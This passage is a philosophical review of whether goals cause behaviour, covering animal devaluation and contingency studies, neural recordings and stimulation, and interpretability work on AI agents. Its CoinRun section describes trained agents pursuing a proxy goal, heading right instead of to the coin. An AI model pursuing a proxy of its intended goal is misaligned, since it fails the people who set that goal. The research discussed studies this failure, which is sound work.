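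The experiments don't show exactly what the tasting changes. The rat may want sucrose less, or it may want pleasant drinks as much as ever but have learned that sucrose isn't one of them, which would be a change in its belief rather than in its more general goal. In either case, a direct connection between seeing the chain and pulling it can't explain the result, because the rats stopped pulling without any new experience of pulling.

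### Habits and the second test

In 1982, Adams found that devaluing a food had less effect on rats' behaviour after long training. Moderately trained rats press a lever less for a food that has lost its value, but extensively trained rats go on pressing (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). The usual interpretation is that the pressing has become a habit, which the lever and its surroundings trigger regardless of what the rat wants. The food helped to form the habit, but its present value no longer controls what the rat does.

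Something other than repetition may produce the change. Dickinson proposed that an animal that always presses at the same high rate no longer experiences how its rewards vary with its pressing. In support of this, behaviour also becomes independent of the outcome after brief training if pressing faster brings little extra food. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that, after long training, eating pellets while full no longer reduced rats' pressing, but attributes this to how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry rather than to the longer training itself. Some of these rats may have kept pressing because they still valued the pellets, not because they had stopped acting on their wants.

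Dickinson and Balleine use two tests to decide whether an action is goal-directed. The action has to change when the outcome loses its value, and it has to change when the action stops producing the outcome. The second test is called contingency degradation. For example, an experimenter might start delivering pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press the lever, so that pressing is pointless even though the rat still wants pellets.

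In the earlier example of the dog with two bowls, the dog's direction depended on both what it wanted and where it believed the food was. Devaluation changes only the want, while contingency degradation changes only the belief. An animal can pass one test and fail the other. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that rats with certain brain lesions ignore changes in contingency but still respond to devaluation.

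Woodward's basic criterion, (M*), is less specific than Dickinson and Balleine's tests, which check for the two causes that an action should have if it is directed at a goal. (M*) would count as a cause anything that changes the pressing, including the brightness of the light in the box. But failing a test doesn't show that an animal's wants don't cause its behaviour. Under (M*), a want is a cause if *some* intervention on it would change the behaviour, and the experimenter may have tried the wrong one or not changed the want at all.

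### Can training turn people's actions into habits?

In a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and co-authors, thirty-one people pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days of training did not.

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to show an effect of this kind, twice by repeating Tricomi's procedure:

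| People | Action | How the outcome lost its value | Amount of training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | experimenters disconnected the electrodes on that wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | experimenters removed that earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | press a key to earn coins | some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
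| 64 | press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | people ate one snack until full | 1 or 3 days |
| 51 | press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | people ate one snack until full | 1 or 3 days |

Devaluation worked in all five experiments. In the first, people's pedal presses fell by an average of 74 percent for the disconnected wrist and 2 percent for the other. But more training did not make people reliably less sensitive to devaluation. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials seemed a little less sensitive than the group with four, but the group with 96 did not. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable if extra training made no difference to the effect of devaluation than if it did.

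The shock and noise experiments are weaker tests of a *want* than the snack experiments. Someone with no electrodes on their left wrist presumably dislikes shocks as much as before, but now believes that none will come. In the snack experiments, people said they wanted the snack less after eating it, and they then pressed less for it than for the other snack.

### When people keep going

Other groups repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of extra training. But Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues noticed that most of their participants had not cut back much on pressing for the devalued snack, even after only one day of training. They suggested that habits had already formed on the first day, so more training could do little to strengthen them.

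Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they could earn it now and eat it later. The researchers therefore used money instead. They trained 107 students to press keys for pictures of gold and diamonds, which added to their pay, and then told them that one of the two would now reduce it. Of these students, 71 (66 percent) clearly cut back. The proportion was higher after three days of training (40 out of 52) than after one (31 out of 55), the opposite of what we would expect if repetition had created a habit.

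The people who cut back least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relationship when they reanalysed data from the two earlier groups. This suggests that some behaviour looked habitual because the intervention had failed to change the goal. However, the correlations were modest, at 0.32 in the new experiment and 0.20 and 0.28 in the older ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The ratings therefore leave most of the variation in persistence unexplained.

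Molinero and colleagues had the same difficulty with contingency degradation. In three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 people, pressing a key at first gave a 60 percent chance of earning coins each second, and not pressing earned nothing. Later, without warning, the chance of coins rose to 90 percent for *not* pressing and stayed at 60 percent for pressing. In the first and third experiments, people went from pressing in about nine seconds out of ten to about four, and how long they had trained with a particular signal made no clear difference. People who kept pressing more tended to believe that pressing still helped. They had not noticed the change, so their pressing could still have been directed at earning coins.

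This weakness is hard to avoid. Experimenters can devalue a food before the test begins, but people have to discover a new contingency during the test, so anyone who discovers it late will seem to be acting out of habit.

Habits do seem to affect people when they have little time to think. Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key to press for each of four symbols, and then changed the correct keys for two of them. People who had practised for four days pressed the old keys by mistake more often than those who had practised for one, but only when they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds. *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues, 2022) found that people were also worse at holding back responses to signals for devalued outcomes when they had to keep something else in mind.

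This fits (M*), which always applies in particular background circumstances. The same change in what someone wants may alter their behaviour if they have four seconds to respond but not if they have half a second. Place can also be one of these circumstances. De Wit and colleagues mention an experiment outside the laboratory in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn than other people did when tested in a cinema, but not when tested in a meeting room.

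### Reading a monkey's target from its neurons

None of these experiments shows whether the exact neural activity that realizes a goal matters. Woodward's favourite evidence on that question comes from Andersen's recordings of monkeys, in which many sequences of firing could realize the same intention. Woodward argues that the monkey would have made the same reach if another of these sequences had occurred, but a different reach if its intention had been different. The intention therefore seems a better candidate for the cause of the reach than the exact sequence.

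The recordings fit this argument but don't establish it. They show a correlation between different sequences and the same reach, like the correlation between a barometer reading and a storm. The neurons might have been copying a signal from another brain region that was moving the arm. Also, List and Menzies say the program learned to recognise intentions "as revealed in their movements", so nobody measured the intention separately from the movement it was supposed to cause.

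The program also got about a third of its predictions wrong. The electrodes may have recorded too few neurons. Or some of the detail that the averages leave out may make a difference to where the monkey reaches, in which case that detail isn't conditionally irrelevant.

The original paper, *Cognitive control signals for neural prosthetics* (Musallam, Corneil and colleagues, 2004), also describes something closer to an intervention. The experimenters decoded the intended targets of three monkeys and used them to move a cursor on a screen while the animals kept still. We know that the neural signals caused the cursor to move, because the experimenters built the connection. If the program uses only average firing rates, the exact sequence of spikes makes no difference to the cursor. But this follows from how the program works, and a monkey's arm might respond to differences in timing that the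 program ignores.

Musallam and colleagues could also decode which drink a monkey preferred and how large or likely a reward it expected. "Goal" in this research can therefore mean either the place the monkey is about to reach for or the drink it hopes to get. If experimenters made the drink unpleasant, the monkey might stop reaching, but we might learn nothing about how its brain selects a target.

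### Producing an intention with an electric current

Stimulating the brain can show more than recording from it, because the experimenter changes something. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009), surgeons applied a current to the brains of seven patients who were awake during operations. When they stimulated the right inferior parietal cortex, patients felt a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. When surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, which is further forward in the brain, patients moved but firmly denied it.

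The current produced an intention and no movement followed, but this is consistent with intentions causing movements, because (M*) doesn't require every intervention on an intention to succeed. The current may also have produced only the *feeling* of intending to move, without the rest of the state that normally leads to movement. A report in The Psychologist suggests that the parietal cortex predicts what a movement will feel like, and that this prediction contributes to the feeling of having decided to move. In that case, the feeling could precede a movement without causing it, as a barometer reading precedes a storm. The premotor results show that people can move without being aware of an intention, but not that intentions never cause movements, just as a light can come on because of a short circuit even if the switch usually controls it.

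Activity elsewhere in the parietal cortex does affect what people do. Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, found that stimulating one such area selectively blocked voluntary hand movements. Tunik, Frey and Grafton, in *Virtual lesions of the anterior intraparietal area disrupt goal-dependent on-line adjustments*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt another area while people were reaching for an object that suddenly changed. The pulse disrupted whichever adjustment the task required, whether changing grip or rotating the forearm. People could still reach for the object in both cases.

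Here, the effect of the same pulse depended on the person's goal. This is good evidence that the area helps people adjust their movements to suit what they are trying to do. It doesn't show whether the area contains the goal or receives signals from somewhere else that does.

For now, devaluation provides better evidence than brain stimulation that goals are causes, because tasting a food or eating one's fill changes a want in an ordinary way, with fewer side effects than a current through the cortex. But devaluation can't test Woodward's claim about realizers, and none of these studies took both of the steps needed to test it. First, an experimenter would have to change the exact sequence of neural firing while keeping the animal's goal the same, and see whether the animal still reached for the same thing. Then they would have to change the goal and see whether the reach changed.

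## Do goals make a difference in artificial agents?

Experimenters can more easily change an agent's goal and its exact internal state separately in an artificial network than in a monkey, because they can rerun the network from the same starting point with only some of its numbers changed. But they still need to know what would count as a goal.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, start from a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

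### A graph with two layers

An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of mechanism variables, one for each event, that determine how the event depends on its causes.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The graph contains three events:

- The mouse chooses to go left or right.
- The mouse ends up in the left or right square. There is ice on the floor, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way.
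- The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

The choice affects the position, and the position affects the utility. The three mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing the ice or the cheese can reverse the best choice:

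| Chance of going where it chose | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the mouse should choose left because it will probably slip to the right. A mouse that learns about these changes will adapt its rule, so the second layer has arrows from the ice and the cheese to the rule. The mouse needs a chance to learn, for instance over many trials. If someone moved the cheese once without warning, its rule would stay the same.

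The mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues test each arrow between mechanisms. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V identifies W as a utility and V as a decision if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's after we stop W from affecting any other event.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds to W's after we stop V from affecting any other event.

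The arrow from the cheese meets both conditions. It meets the first automatically, because the utility doesn't affect any other event. It meets the second because, if the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to adapt its rule to where the cheese is. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition, because if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it found cheese, the mouse would stop adapting its rule to how slippery the floor was.

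Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available rule and that experimenters can change any mechanism in a way the agent can respond to.

### Does this test change the goal?

In the example, the mouse wants cheese throughout the test, and experimenters change only the floor and where the cheese is likely to be.

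The mathematics does allow an experimenter to change how much the mouse values cheese, but it doesn't distinguish this from moving the cheese. Suppose we leave the cheese where it was and make the mouse averse to it, so that its utility is 1 if it avoids the cheese. It now gets a utility of 1 with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. A mouse that likes cheese would face the same probabilities if the cheese were on the left 90 percent of the time, so the two changes are the same intervention in this graph. A psychologist who studies devaluation would consider them very different, because only the first changes what the animal wants.

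The definition also excludes most trained networks. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a network's settings, or weights, so that the network's actions earn more reward. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so if the effects of its actions then change, the network generally carries on as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the network it produces. They treat a thermostat the same way. It would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler.

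Kenton and colleagues think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is plausible, but it has the same limitation as Dretske's account of how past meals wired a dog's brain. It explains how the network came to pursue something, but not what inside the finished network makes it pursue it now. A thermostat has a dial we can turn, even if it can't adapt to a new heater, and a frozen network may contain something similar.

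Language models are harder to classify. A model that is told the world has changed may act differently even though its weights are the same. The result of the test seems to depend on whether we treat the message as information about a mechanism or as an ordinary input.

The result also depends on the level of description. Many systems contain a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which uses those estimates to choose actions. Described in detail, such a system consists of two agents. The actor tries to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic tries to make accurate estimates. Described more coarsely, the system is a single agent that tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, but warn that someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence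 its reward.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses. It has three steps:

1. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random behaviour that achieves it.
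2. From these, pick the behaviour that best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the average log-probability of random guesses from the average log-probability of these predictions.

Their mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and there is no ice. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is then that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average log-probability of this prediction is

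0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, so its log-probability is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the prediction is certain and has a log-probability of 0, so the score is 0.69, which is one bit. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this.)

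In the measure's causal graph, the cheese's location affects the mouse's movement, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher adds the mouse's goal to the graph as a hypothesis, and nobody intervenes on it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the goal causes the movement.

Suppose there is always a small lamp above the cheese, and the mouse runs towards lights. It scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching cheese and 0.69 for the goal of reaching light. If we move the lamp to the other side, the mouse follows the lamp. The goal of reaching cheese predicted its behaviour without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a score applies only to the kind of situation in which it was measured. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that merely correlate with them.

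An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the score measures how strong the evidence is that an agent is aiming for a goal. They gave simulated agents a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge, and calculated the best behaviour for goal regions of different sizes. The agent with a one-square goal scored 37.8 and the agent with a four-square goal scored 18.9, although both behaved optimally. An easier goal can be reached in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they used an algorithm to find the best-fitting goal, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agents always went for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted their behaviour better.

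The choice of variables matters too. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing whatever it does. Like a batting average, that goal is not distinct from the behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. They object similarly to *Discovering Agents*. We can model the same mouse with or without separate mechanism variables, and the paper's procedure finds an agent only if we include them.

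A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by calculating

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance its capabilities allow − random performance).

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a language model is capable of by giving it the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, using noisy measurements. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model measures blocks well enough to build 17 cm towers but its towers average only 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17.

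Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. These results help show how fully a model pursues the goal it has been given, but they don't identify anything inside the model that directs it towards that goal.

### Is there anything inside to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that scores like these only measure how well a formal model fits a system, and they also doubt that looking inside the system would help. Different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways, and so can different parts of one network. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

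This result shows that it can be hard to decode what a network does from its weights, but it is much weaker evidence that goals aren't causes. A classifier has to find something many networks share, whereas an experimenter who wants to redirect one network only has to find the right part of that network. Similarly, we can turn up a mechanical thermostat without knowing how a digital one stores its setting.

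Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal may not be fully inside the agent. A mouse might be searching for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. That seems to fit how we use the word "goal", but an experimenter can still test what the mouse responds to by offering it something yellow that isn't cheese.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour made more difference to its behaviour than shape.

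Langosco and colleagues also used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent with the goal of reaching the coin would behave just like one whose only goal was to go right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

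The agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end rather than just going right. To test this, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. It reached this wall in 114 trials and went through it every time. However, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin on the screen made no clear difference to those estimates. The critic's estimates shape the actor's training, so they may help explain how the agent learned to go right, but they are poor predictors of where it will go next.

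An agent that often reaches the coin may not be looking for it. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent reached the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent reached it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

These experiments changed only the agent's environment. Their effects were systematic, and the experiments are good evidence that the coin's location made little difference to where the agent went. But they can't show whether an internal state directed the agent to the right, because they didn't change any such state.

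Training an agent differently changes what it pursues. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2 percent of the training levels had coins in random places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents could reach coins placed anywhere if the coins in training were spread over the last fifth of the level. But retraining may change any of the network's weights, including some that affect its behaviour in ways unrelated to coins, so it is too crude to count as an intervention on the goal alone.

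### Changing a target inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, intervened directly on one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. Training had rewarded the network for reaching cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three measurements of distance correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4 percent of mazes, while always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right in 71.4 percent.

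About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues inspected them and identified 11 that tracked where the cheese was. They then copied the activity of these 11 channels from one maze to another and checked the network's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. This action changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

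This comes close to the test that was missing from the research on animals. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place changes the exact numbers in the channels but not the location they stand for. Copying from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changes both. The location made much more difference than the exact numbers did, as Woodward's claim about intentions would lead us to expect, but the exact numbers were not completely irrelevant. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak influence on behaviour that doesn't depend on where the cheese is. (A figure of 40 percent is not as low as it may seem, because two cheese locations can require the same first step.)

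They also built "vectors", patterns of activity that they could add to the network or subtract from it. One came from comparing mazes with and without cheese, and the other was meant to represent the attraction of the top right-hand corner.

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| subtract the cheese vector | goes for the cheese much less |
| add the cheese vector | no effect on going for the cheese |
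| add the corner vector | goes for the corner more |
| subtract the corner vector | goes for the corner no less |

Turning these vectors up and down doesn't have opposite effects, as it would if they worked like a volume knob. The patterns are causes by (M*), since some changes to them change what the network does, but they don't give the systematic control that Campbell expects of a control variable.

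Mini and colleagues could often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value at the corresponding place in the grid. They measured success by the typical probability of each correct step towards the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.647 a step, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is about 1 percent. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these changes, and the network was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route. Other parts of the network must therefore also track the cheese.

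It is less clear that these experiments changed a *want*. "Goal" could mean the place the network is heading for or, as in the monkey experiments, the kind of thing it is trying to reach. The 11 channels represent where the cheese is, so changing them seems more like misleading a hungry dog about which bowl contains food than making it thirsty. Even subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The experiments are good evidence that an internal target can cause behaviour, but only indirect evidence that a preference for cheese does.

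### Changing a plan

Researchers have found plans inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an agent's future moves from its internal activity. The most useful probe predicted which way each box would move. When the researchers changed the network's activity so that this probe gave a different prediction, the boxes later moved differently. They regard this as strong evidence that the network represents and uses a plan. They found only very limited evidence that it searches among alternative plans, and no mechanism for comparing the plans' values.

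*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to steer agents in levels with a shortcut for either the player or a box. As a control, it repeated the interventions with random probes. In a small one-layer network, the interventions on the player's route were very successful.

Here the researchers changed something inside the agent, and its behaviour changed in the direction they predicted. They changed the agent's means but not its end, so it still tried to get the boxes onto the marked squares, but by a different route. In human terms, this is more direct evidence that intentions cause actions than that desires do.

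*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since analysed in much more detail how a Sokoban network forms its plans. Describing this mechanism in detail doesn't make the plan any less a cause of the network's behaviour.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model saw a maze as a grid of text symbols and had to move to a square marked G. It made a best possible move 97.3 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

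When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the square marked G" therefore predicts most of what the model does but doesn't fully explain what attracts it.

Most of the research on the model's internals involved decoding. A probe trained on activity in the middle layers could identify what was in a square up to 75.7 percent of the time. The probe's output often left G's exact position uncertain, but even on the largest grids the position it rated most likely was on average less than two squares away. Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against this decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the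 decoded one.

This hints that some failures came from false beliefs rather than from a lack of interest in the goal. But overall, the decoded map was a worse guide to the model's behaviour than the real grid was. Judged by the map, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were right, compared with about 87 percent judged by the real grid. A mistake in the probe can also look like a mistake in the model.

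Arghal and colleagues also intervened on the model's internal activity. They recorded it on one 7 by 7 grid and copied it into a run on another grid, with either the model or G in a different place. They chose pairs of grids with no correct move in common, so that a successful intervention would change the move.

Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, provided the copied activity was for the grid itself or for the point just before the model's answer. When both grids required the same move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 attempts.

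Being able to decode information from a model's activity doesn't show that the information affects its behaviour. A probe could read the rough position of G from layer 15, but replacing the activity in that layer didn't affect what the model did. The layer may still play a causal role, because other layers may have supplied the original information instead, just as Billy would have broken the window if Suzy hadn't.

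Copying every layer had a perfectly systematic effect, but this reveals little about how the model pursues its goal. Copying all the activity for the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying all the activity just before the answer largely copies the answer. The interventions also changed only where things were, while the instruction to reach G stayed the same in every run.

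An instruction is rather like the dial on a thermostat, and it is easy to change. Experimenters could tell the model to reach the key in some runs and G in others, using the same grid for both. They could then look for internal activity that differs between the two kinds of run, and copy it from a run with the key instruction into a run with the G instruction. If the model then went to the key wherever the key was, and still found its way around the walls, they would have changed its goal without changing its information about the maze.
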